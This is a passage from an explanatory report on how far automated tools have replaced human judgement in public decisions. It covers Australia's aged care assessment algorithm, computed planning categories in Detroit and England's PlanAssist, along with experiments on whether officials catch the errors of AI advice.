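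Officials gave consistency as the main reason. The old Home Care Packages programme had four levels and gave assessors a lot of discretion. Pugh said that people with similar clinical needs often got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 percent of packages were approved at the highest level in 2024–25, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 percent. A gap that wide suggests assessors were applying different standards, though some places may also have had frailer applicants.

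The government had some reason to worry that overrides would bring the old differences back. Kentucky's judges rejected the default so often that most of the expected change in release rates never happened. But the department could have limited overrides without forbidding them, by comparing override rates between organisations and questioning organisations with unusual rates. The software already recorded a reason for each override.

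Money was the other consideration. Pugh linked generous assessments to A$4 billion that recipients of the old packages had not spent. Rae made the same point in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), adding that some people had waited ten months just for an assessment. The unspent money may mean that assessors gave people more than they needed, but it may also mean that people couldn't find a provider or were saving for when they became frailer. Peter Willcocks, a consumer representative on the government's advisory panel for the tool, argued that the design was meant to reduce spending, according to HelloCare (2026). The timing of the decision fits that view, though a budget process is also where a government would normally settle how a new programme distributes funds.

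The department also cites the law, which it reads as ruling out any ongoing classification other than the tool's. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act requires delegates to classify people by the methods in the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules gives the criteria for each level. These provisions explain why an individual assessor cannot depart from the result, but not why the government wanted this restriction, because the budget decision came before the Rules, which date from 2025. In Aged Care Insite, Health Minister Mark Butler defended the assessment system as a clear recommendation of the Royal Commission into Aged Care. But according to the summary among the department's papers, the commission recommended a single assessment process to replace two existing ones. The summary does not mention taking the final decision away from assessors.

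According to a Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, released emails show that the department warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would be unable to override the algorithm. The papers in FOI 26-2690 do not confirm this. They include the talking points for assessment organisations and an email of 14 October 2025 in which officials agreed on wording about overrides, but no email to the minister. Much of the set is blacked out and the department may have released other papers, so the claim could still be true. A warning in late October could not have prompted a decision made in a budget process the year before. It would, however, make it harder to defend Rae's reply in March 2026 that talk of a removed override rested on a "misunderstanding" (HelloCare, 2026).

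### What the trial tested

The department usually answers doubts about accuracy by saying that it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. The assessments, 22,002 in total, came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and was meant mainly to collect data for designing the classification.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, mainly considering whether they were fit for building a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It advised that such a system should run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The depression scale and the two incontinence scales were each completed by fewer than 3 percent of participants (under 660 people), probably because the others did not meet the criteria for using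 them.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The two accounts are compatible, because collecting 22,002 sets of answers to design a formula does not test whether the finished formula gives the right people the right funding.

Critics also question how the tool combines its instruments. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* notes that error rates compound when an assessment uses several of them. Suppose that each instrument is right 95 percent of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that all are right is then 81 percent with four instruments (0.95⁴) and 57 percent with all 11. These hypothetical figures overstate the danger, because assessors rarely need every instrument and a small error in one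 may leave the final level unchanged. Still, validating each instrument separately does not validate the classification.

### The Ombudsman's report

In September 2025, two months before the launch, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published *What if the computer is wrong* (2025). This short report, prompted by one man's complaint, explains why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation of the IAT. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review.

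The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The investigation covered the funding algorithm and a separate one that sets priority categories for Support at Home. One concern was that assessors cannot change a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. Another was that the public could not find out how answers led to results. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt. One was for a route to review, plain-language explanations, and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

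The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. In one of the released emails, written a year earlier, an official had said that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official meant that the equations are simple enough to understand, whereas the Ombudsman's complaint was about what the department had disclosed. The department published information on the funding algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

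In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had taken place under the old law and with older versions of the tool.

The Ombudsman did not check the results for clinical accuracy or estimate how many people got a wrong one. MND Australia, which represents people with motor neurone disease, had urged the Ombudsman to examine the algorithm itself, and noted that the Australian and New Zealand society for geriatric medicine did not consider it clinically robust. The Ombudsman's finding is strong evidence about transparency and the lack of a safeguard, but it does not establish how accurate the tool is.

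The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### The Senate and the override bill

A Senate committee went further in an interim report in November 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm and found that flawed scoring was severely delaying care and driving up costs. In that account, older people are ending up in hospital before they get the support they need.

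It is hard to tell how much of this harm the algorithm caused. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) also names flaws in the tool as one reason people decline faster, along with long waits for assessments and services, the structure of co-payments, rising prices and too much reliance on hardship processes. An override would help someone whom the tool had placed two levels too low, but it would not get them a care worker or reduce their co-payment.

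Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, had already put forward a bill to bring back the assessors' power to override the tool. As Liao describes it, the bill would let qualified assessors change a result they judge to be clinically wrong, and would require each decision notice to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thinks the algorithm got their case wrong could ask for a new assessment.

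The bill was before the Senate in July 2026. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has since passed it and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. Aged Care Insite instead reports a Senate motion, which does not bind the government. The override had not become law by late November, when the committee was still asking for it.

### Can a later review replace judgement at the start?

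The government has chosen to improve what happens after the algorithm produces a result, rather than let assessors override it. In June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. It then added an escalation pathway for complex cases, in which assessors can change what goes into the system but the algorithm still sets the funding. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

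People already have 28 days from the notice to ask the department to reconsider a classification. Between November 2025 and early June 2026 the department received 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about ten times the earlier monthly rate, although publicity about the tool probably encouraged some of the requests. Liao gives the outcomes of the 606 requests the department had finalised.

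| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

In the 224 requests that ended with the department either affirming or changing its decision, it changed the decision 59 percent of the time. That rate is a poor guide to assessments as a whole, since people with a strong case are more likely to make a request and persist with it, but it does show that many of those who persisted had good reason to.

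Very few people ask. Rae put the number of assessments in the first half of 2026 at about 250,000, so requests amounted to roughly 0.4 percent of them. Nobody has measured the tool's error rate, but if it were 2 percent, 5,000 of those assessments would be wrong, about five times the number of requests. An assessor who could override the tool could correct an error without waiting for a frail person or an exhausted relative to notice it and write to the department.

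In early June, 383 of the 989 requests were still open. By the time a person with a fast-moving disease gets an answer, they may need a different level of care from the one in dispute.

A reviewer may also lack the power to help. If the Rules allow only one classification for a given set of answers, as the department maintains, a reviewer who finds the answers accurate seems bound to reach the same classification. Review can then help a client whose assessor recorded a wrong answer, but not one whose situation the questions fail to capture. The exceptional-circumstances route will help that second client only if its reviewers can depart from the algorithm's result.

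One advantage of central review is that a small team that sees difficult cases from the whole country can apply standards more consistently than thousands of assessors. This was the government's reason for the reform. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the escalation pathway "a sensible approach", but its chief executive, Craig Gear, wanted it to include independent advocates, provide clearer routes of appeal, and allow for changes in a person's condition.

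Others who helped shape the tool want the assessor's judgement back. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, who represented the same network on the working group, described the finished system as a betrayal of the group's intention to include assessors' notes and adjustments. The two approaches could be combined by letting assessors send doubtful results straight to reviewers with power to change them, and giving clients the higher level of care in the meantime. Assessors, who have met the clients, would identify possible errors, and the central team would keep decisions consistent.

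### Computed budgets in the disability scheme

Australia is planning a similar arrangement for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided planning tools that would generate a participant's budget after an assessment of their support needs, which critics call "robo-planning". Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, treats the NDIS and aged care as part of one trend towards unaccountable algorithms. The tools would still be decision support if planners could change a budget that did not fit a participant's needs. The pressure to forbid such changes may be strong, because the government also wants to slow the scheme's growth. Its May 2026 budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years, and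 in August the Senate was expected to pass a bill that kept most of the proposed cuts, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026).

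## How far has the shift gone in urban planning?

Urban planning has moved less towards computed decisions than aged care has. Aged care assessors in Australia must accept the computed funding level, whereas planning officers and councillors can still reject the software's output. Computed categories have had more influence over which neighbourhoods get public money. In 2026, English councils also began testing a tool that recommends whether to approve a loft conversion.

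### The large urban models

In the 1960s American planners hoped to forecast how a whole city would respond to a new motorway or housing programme. *Models in planning* (Batty, 2001) traces planners' use of the word "model" to that decade, when computers could first handle large data sets routinely. Ira Lowry built an early example for Pittsburgh in 1964. It started with factories and other employers that sell outside the region, placed their workers' homes within reach of those jobs, and added the shops and services the households would use. It then housed the service workers and repeated the process. If every ten workers support four service jobs, 1,000 factory jobs lead to 400 service jobs, those lead to 160 more, and the total settles at about 1,667 jobs. In principle, a planner could move a factory on the map and see where houses and traffic would follow.

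Pittsburgh and San Francisco also got models under the federal Community Renewal Program. San Francisco invested $500,000 in its model and abandoned it because it cost too much to use. Garry Brewer wrote a book criticising both models on practical, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds. *Problems in Urban Modeling* (DeLeon, 1973) recommended the book to the politicians, bureaucrats and consultants it was about.

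The best-known attack came from the planner Douglass Lee in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973). Lee concluded that the models had achieved none of their goals, and that for each goal there was either a cheaper way to get the information or a more useful question to ask. The seven "sins" Lee listed included being designed to reproduce too much at once, needing more data than cities had, and giving results too coarse for the choices officials faced. Cheaper computing and better data have since fixed some of these problems, but councils still find it hard to challenge a model that nobody on their staff understands.

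### New York's fire stations

A much simpler model had more effect on a city. From 1968, the New York City-Rand Institute, set up by the city and the research organisation RAND, worked with the fire department on how many fire companies the city needed and where to put them (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975). In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies, permanently moved seven others, and began sending fewer companies to some alarms in areas with many fires.

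These changes rested partly on a formula in RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974). It predicts travel time from a region's area, its number of fire companies, how often alarms come in and how long each alarm keeps companies busy. In simplified form, the average distance to a fire is proportional to √(area ÷ number of free companies).

Suppose two districts have the same fire hazard and each cover nine square miles. Every alarm occupies one company for an hour, and the constant in the formula is 0.6.

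| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Fire companies | 12 | 5 |
| Alarms per hour | 3 | 1 |
| Free companies, on average | 9 | 4 |
| Average distance to a fire | 0.60 miles | 0.90 miles |
| Distance after one company moves to the quiet district | 0.64 miles | 0.80 miles |

The move narrows the gap between the districts from 0.30 to 0.17 miles. But three-quarters of the alarms come from the busy district, so the average distance across all alarms rises slightly, from 0.675 to 0.679 miles. A city can use the formula either to give each district equal protection or to minimize the average trip, but somebody has to choose between those goals.

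New York chose to balance response times across areas with the same hazard. According to a document from the fire officers' union, the UFOA, the analysts looked for areas with "favorable response times", where the city could close a company and still respond as fast as in comparable areas. In the example, the busy district is such an area.

Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, blame RAND's recommendations for much of the burning of the South Bronx in the 1970s. The link is plausible, but the effect of closing fire companies is hard to separate from that of landlords who had stopped maintaining their buildings. The 1972 changes also disbanded fewer than 2 percent of the city's fire companies, although RAND kept making recommendations until 1976.

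Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* reports that officials used RAND's report to justify closures in the Bronx and Harlem but ignored its recommendations for closures in wealthier areas. The model was therefore decision support, since officials could and did reject its results, but the rejections helped people who already had influence. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) warns that the related model it describes gives only a general picture for each region and cannot evaluate specific locations.

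### Planning support systems

After Lee's critique, many planners settled for less ambitious software. Britton Harris, a prominent modeller in the 1960s, later promoted "planning support systems", which help planners draw up and compare alternatives. Richard Klosterman's 1990s program What if? is a good example. Planners enter assumptions about growth and rate how suitable each piece of land is for each use. The program then assigns the growth to the most suitable land and maps the result. It is not meant to predict the future, and planners can change an assumption and run it again. This fits a semi-structured decision, in which software calculates the consequences and people choose.

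The choice still narrows before anyone votes. Suppose a town can afford to service one new housing site, and planners score two sites out of ten on safety from flooding and access to public transport. Site A scores 9 and 3, and site B scores 4 and 8. If flooding counts for 60 percent of the total, A wins by 6.6 to 5.6. If transport counts for 60 percent, B wins by 6.4 to 5.4. Councillors who see three scenarios that all use the same weights can debate density and street layout without learning that a small change in the weights would have moved the housing to the other site. Allotments on site A affect its score only if someone has made them an indicator.

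A planner can reduce this problem by showing councillors scenarios with different weights. This takes little computing time, but the planner has to admit how much of the result depends on judgement.

### Sorting neighbourhoods into market types

Classification returned to planning with the Market Value Analysis (MVA). By 2000 Philadelphia had lost about a quarter of its 1950 population and had some 25,000 vacant homes. Its mayor asked The Reinvestment Fund, a community development lender, to analyze the housing market. The analysis would guide demolition, repairs and other services, and support a $295 million bond issue. Ira Goldstein, who directed this work at the fund, explains the method in the Federal Reserve's *Market Value Analysis*.

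The analysts collect data for each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. The usual indicators are house prices and how much they vary, vacant homes and land, foreclosures, owner-occupation, subsidised rentals, commercial land use and density. To compare dollars with percentages, they typically convert each figure to a z-score, its difference from the city average divided by the standard deviation. Cluster analysis then groups areas with similar scores.

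In a hypothetical city, the average house costs $100,000, with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the average vacancy rate is 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. An area with $50,000 houses and 18 percent vacancy has z-scores of −1 for price and +1 for vacancy. A second area, with $60,000 houses and 16 percent vacancy, has −0.8 and +0.75. A third, with $150,000 houses and 2 percent vacancy, has +1 and −1. On a graph of the two scores, the first two areas are 0.3 apart and the third is 2.8 from the first, so the software groups the first two together without any instruction that vacancy is bad.

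People make several judgements along the way. The analysts spend three to five days or more driving around the city with the map. The early groupings usually don't match what the analysts and local experts see, so the analysts adjust the model and run it again. Baltimore's 2008 analysis had nine final types, ranging from areas with a median price of $615,915 and almost no vacant housing to areas with a median price of $36,119, where 27 percent of homes had vacancy notices.

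City officials then decide what each type gets. Baltimore used to direct its development money by need, but as funds shrank it began to put money where the market had some strength to build on. Baltimore City Planning Department's *Housing Market Typology* explains that the city may need to demolish whole blocks in distressed markets but can demolish more selectively in stable ones. According to Reinvestment Fund, as the company is now called, the analysis also guides Baltimore's programme of physical improvements. Cities still commission these maps, and Reinvestment Fund (2026) released a new one for the Richmond area of Virginia in April.

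### Detroit and the charge of redlining

Detroit used a Market Value Analysis (MVA) when it had a $155 million deficit and had lost more than a million residents since 1950. In July 2011 Mayor Dave Bing announced different services for three types of neighbourhood, as CBS News' *Bing Details Neighborhood Development Plans* reported. Police, fire and ambulance services were to stay the same everywhere.

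| Type | Condition | Services that would get more attention |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Highest prices, homes in good condition | Code enforcement, street lighting, tree trimming, attracting businesses |
| Transitional | Mixed renting and owning, various stages of decline | Demolition, boarding up empty buildings, roads, water and sewerage |
| Distressed | Long decline, many vacant homes | Demolition, vacant lots, recreation |

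Michigan Public (2011) describes earlier talk of "shrinking" the city and encouraging people to leave its worst areas. After strong protests, the mayor postponed the announcement and presented a far less ambitious plan, promising not to force anyone to move.

The categories still had consequences. CBS News' *Detroit Setting Services By Neighborhood Condition* reports that the city wanted to steer $9.5 million in federal housing money to developers with projects in stable neighbourhoods. A senior planning official said it would be irresponsible to let them build in distressed ones. Under that policy, even a good project in a distressed area had little chance of funding. A favourable category had drawbacks too. Inspectors checked about 2,100 buildings in a stronger neighbourhood, where one homeowner complained of being ticketed for chipped paint.

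Goldstein, Schrecker and Rosch estimate in *Demographics and Characteristics of Middle Neighborhoods in Select Legacy Cities* that 38 percent of Detroit's population, about 270,000 people, lived in weak markets, compared with 8 percent in strong markets. They caution that the boundaries between these broad groups are partly subjective.

The geographer Sara Safransky argues in *Geographies of Algorithmic Violence* (2020) that such assessments could lead to a new kind of municipal redlining. Redlining, which the US government encouraged from the 1930s, was the practice of marking Black neighbourhoods as bad risks and denying them mortgages. Redlining is partly why these neighbourhoods have low prices and high vacancy today, so a city that invests where the market is strong may withhold money from the places it damaged. Safransky also argues that data-driven planning can make a political choice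 look like a technical one.

Vinhcent Le of the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for investment in such neighbourhoods, makes a similar case in Governing's *Algorithmic Redlining Is Real. Why Not Algorithmic Greenlining?* Le writes that Detroit used the MVA to justify reducing and disconnecting water and sewage services in its weakest markets, and that Indianapolis used it to exclude its most distressed areas from home-repair programmes.

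Goldstein replied that the analysis is not a black box, because the fund discloses every variable and how it combines them, and local residents' groups and officials discuss the results. The Philadelphia programme cleaned up thousands of vacant lots and offered cheap loans to people with poor credit. In Goldstein's account, Detroit's analysis helped direct resources to its most challenged neighbourhoods, and Indianapolis matched every neighbourhood with a suitable set of programmes. Goldstein adds that the Detroit policy did not favour white neighbourhoods over Black ones, because the city was 83 percent Black at the time.

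The reply is convincing on transparency, but publishing the variables doesn't show that using them to allocate money is fair. Detroit's overall racial makeup is also a poor guide to that of particular neighbourhoods, and a policy can harm the poorest Black areas while helping better-off Black ones. The news reports from 2011 partly support both sides. The city planned more demolition and recreation services for distressed areas, but it also tried to keep federal housing money out of them.

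Le prefers CalEnviroScreen, a Californian tool that scores communities on pollution, unemployment and other burdens. The state uses the score to decide which communities are eligible for certain investments, so the places with the greatest problems come first. Changing the indicators reverses who benefits, but it does not give officials more discretion. A score that determines eligibility is closer to a decision-producing algorithm than a map that officials consult when they allocate services.

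Detroit also continued to favour stronger neighbourhoods after Bing's plan. *Detroit's Strategic Neighborhood Fund* (2021), by the University of Michigan survey project DMACS, explains that the city and its partners chose ten neighbourhoods for a later fund because they seemed likely to benefit quickly. The criteria included population density, a central shopping street and strong local leadership. A city doesn't need cluster analysis to adopt this policy.

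### Digitising England's planning records

English planning officers have to check each application against local rules, many of them in old paper files. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government has tried several kinds of AI for this. Its paper *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence to streamline the planning process* (2024) describes an early trial in which a chatbot answered questions about councils' local plans. The chatbot was right 76 percent of the time about how many homes a council planned over the plan's lifetime, but only 43 percent about what the council was doing on climate change. AI models have improved greatly since that trial.

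Extract, a tool available to every English council since June 2026, turns scanned planning documents into digital maps and records. It supplies data but makes no recommendations. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence tested it on 413 documents for the *Extract evaluation* and estimated how often the tool's maps would need only minor edits.

| Document | What it does | Maps needing only minor edits |
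|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | Protects the character of an area | 81–89% |
| Article 4 direction | Removes owners' right to make certain changes without permission | 40–58% |
| Tree preservation order | Protects particular trees | 58–72% |

For the areas in the top two rows, a map counted as good if it overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 80 percent, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. A square 100 metres wide that the software draws 10 metres too far east would pass, because 9,000 ÷ 11,000 is 82 percent. But the map would omit a 10-metre strip on the west side and wrongly include one on the east. A house in either strip would get the wrong rules unless a reviewer noticed.

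The evaluation therefore concludes that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution" and that users must check its work. Extract usually drafts a record in about two minutes, compared with 15 minutes to two hours by hand, but checking and correcting the draft reduces the expected saving to about half of the total time. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that 50 planning authorities were using the tool and had processed over 1,000 documents within weeks.

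### A recommendation on the loft conversion

The ministry's other tool, Augmented Planning Decisions, goes further. The government announced the prototype in June 2026 in *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, along with an £8.2 million contract for Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty. The tool handles householder applications, such as extensions and loft conversions, which make up nearly 70 percent of the roughly 350,000 planning applications in England each year. The government aims to cut the usual wait for a decision from eight weeks to four.

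The software checks the applicant's details, finds the relevant policies, assesses whether the proposal complies and summarises neighbours' comments. Maltby and Leow (2026), who work at Faculty, write in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* that councils now receive more objections because people write them with AI. They explain that, after these steps, the tool recommends that the officer accept the application, with or without conditions, or decline it. The officer can change or overrule the recommendation. Larter and Thacker (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, add that the tool also drafts the officer's report, including the reasons and any conditions, and cites the policies so that the officer can verify them.

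MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says that the tool helps officers and does not "decide on their behalf". That is accurate, but the tool's draft gives the officer a default decision, which goes beyond the administrative work the ministry emphasises.

Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing the prototype in May. By the end of October, it had been renamed PlanAssist and had cut the time officers spent assessing householder applications by up to 58 percent, according to *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026). *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (Blake, 2026) reports that 12 more authorities will join.

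The announced time saving of "up to" 58 percent is the best result rather than the average. It covers only officers' working time, which is just part of an applicant's wait, since neighbours normally have at least 21 days to comment. The announced result does not show how often officers overruled the tool or whether its recommendations were right, which would be better evidence of who decides than the time saved.

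In April 2025 California announced a tool from the company Archistar for people rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires. It checks their designs against local building and zoning codes before they apply for permits, so they can correct mistakes early. Local officials still issue the permits. Checking a building code requirement, such as the minimum width of a door, suits a computer better than most planning questions, such as whether an extension is in keeping with the street.

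### Why planners and councillors still decide

Planning has few of the conditions that made Dutch student grants easy to automate. People disagree about its aims. An extension that gives one family a bedroom may block the light to the kitchen next door, and no statute fixes how to weigh the bedroom against the light. Sites also differ, so the same extension may be harmless behind one house and overbearing behind another. Residents can object, and they may know about a drainage problem that isn't in any file. For larger schemes, councillors can vote against their own officers' advice and answer for it at the next election. Detroit's residents could make the mayor change the plan, although they had no means of changing the clusters.

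Householder applications come closest to the Dutch conditions. There are nearly 250,000 a year, and many are routine. More than 300 councils decide them, but the councils could all share a national tool.

England has also reduced the role of elected councillors. New rules on which applications go to a planning committee took effect on 31 October 2026, according to Beeston Civic Society's *Planning decisions are changing from 31 October* (2026). Black Country Radio's *Inspectors’ decisions may be clues for new planning regulations* reports councillors' complaints that unelected officers will now make almost all decisions. *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants the government to review the rules a year earlier than planned because it fears they could weaken local democracy.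 Officers already decided most small applications, so the change matters less for a typical loft conversion than for a disputed one, where a committee could have given neighbours a public hearing before councillors who had not drafted the report on the application.

The ministry promises that a planning officer will always take part in the decision and will continue to weigh competing considerations. It also has a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions". The goal is compatible with the promise if "processing" means only preparing the file. If it includes the decision, the officer will not have time to weigh considerations such as a neighbour's loss of light, and will be able to do little more than confirm the recommendation.

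## Do officials judge for themselves once they see a computed result?

An English planning officer may overrule PlanAssist, but that power is useful only if the officer can tell when a recommendation is wrong. Experiments suggest that people accept many wrong results and reject many right ones, and that how much they rely on a tool often has little to do with its accuracy.

### How to read an override rate

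Suppose software proposes 2,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and three officials each handle the whole batch. Whenever an official overrides a wrong proposal, the new decision is right.

| Official | Wrong proposals overridden | Right proposals overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 5% | 40 |
| Erratic | 5 | 95 | 5% | 190 |
| Deferential | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

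The careful and erratic officials have the same override rate, but the erratic one, who overrides at random, makes almost five times as many mistakes and does worse than the official who signs everything. A perfect official would also have an override rate of 5 percent, the same as the Spanish police officers who used VioGén.

Researchers must know which results were wrong to distinguish deference from agreement. Offices rarely know this about live cases, so experimenters use cases with known answers and randomly assign people to see a wrong result, a right result or none. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test.

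Other experiments give everyone the same wrong advice but tell some people it came from software and others that it came from a colleague. This tests whether people defer to computers in particular.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the computed result without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and still follow the result. An official who refuses a late sickness claim without opening the hospital letter in the file shows the weak form, while one who refuses it after reading the letter shows the strong form. More time per case might help the official who didn't open the letter, but it would do little for the one who read it.

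### Wrong answers for benefits caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The experimenters set the chatbot's accuracy in advance, from 53 percent in the least accurate version to 100 percent in the most accurate.

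| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the poor-quality chatbots helped on average, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the experimenters had prepared a wrong suggestion, caseworkers alone were right 38 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion cut that by 18 percentage points, and a right one raised it by 35. On the easy questions, which about 75 percent of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by roughly two-thirds, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right alone.

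To do more good than harm, a chatbot must be right much more often on easy questions than on the full set. Across all 35 questions, a right suggestion adds about 35 points and a wrong one removes about 18, so the chatbot needs to be right only about 34 percent of the time. On easy questions, a right suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one removes about 50, so it must be right about 83 percent of the time. Only four of the questions were easy, so the 83 percent figure is rough. It still suggests that a tool could improve an office's average performance while making its routine work worse.

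Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was almost zero (0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and this rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's accuracy. An override rate of about 30 percent is too low for a chatbot that is wrong 47 percent of the time and too high for one that is always right.

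The client's age or sex made no significant difference to accuracy on questions where it was irrelevant to the answer. The chatbot's suggestions also had little effect on speed, as caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. The experiment may overstate how hard it is for caseworkers to catch the chatbot's mistakes, because participants were asked not to look anything up. In an office they could check the policy manual if they had a reason to doubt the chatbot and time to do so.

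### Does it matter that the advice comes from a computer?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise and the list gave them all the evidence they needed to grade the work. The grade they saw was always wrong. It was too harsh for some exercises, which deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which deserved 2. Half the teachers were told that a colleague had given the grade and half that an AI had. They then gave their own grade.

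When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 0.3 points (22 percent) further away, after statistical adjustment. When the grade was too lenient, the average distance was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

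A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points off. The label therefore explains only a small part of the remaining error, and most of it was there even when teachers thought they were correcting a colleague. An official who starts from a number may stay too close to it whether a person or software produced it. If the same pattern held in a benefits office, however, officials would leave overly strict results in place more often when they came from software, and claimants would be worse off.

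Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the AI label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

In Dutch experiments, people were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked participants to judge teachers whose predicted performance contradicted other evidence about them. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The experiments used two samples of Dutch residents (605 and 904 people) and one of 1,345 civil servants.

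This null result is strong evidence against the idea that officials trust a computer simply because it is a computer, at least when they first encounter it. It doesn't show that they judged independently, since they could have relied just as heavily on the expert. The participants also encountered the algorithm only once, in a survey. Officials who have seen a tool get hundreds of routine cases right may check the next one less carefully.

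### Advice that fits what people already think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it confirms a stereotype or an existing belief. Participants in the sample of 904 were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It again made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction.

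The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest it had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant. If the scandal was the reason, the effect may fade as staff leave and memories weaken.

*‘Just like I thought’* tested a realistic mock system for predictive policing with Dutch police officers and found that they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. The officers did not follow the software blindly, but if they reject only the recommendations that contradict their intuition, a good system cannot correct that intuition when it is wrong.

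Professionals outside government have behaved similarly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some got advice from an ordinary AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so the quality of the AI still affected the outcome. An early account by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, and a later one (EU Policy Lab, 2025) added that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

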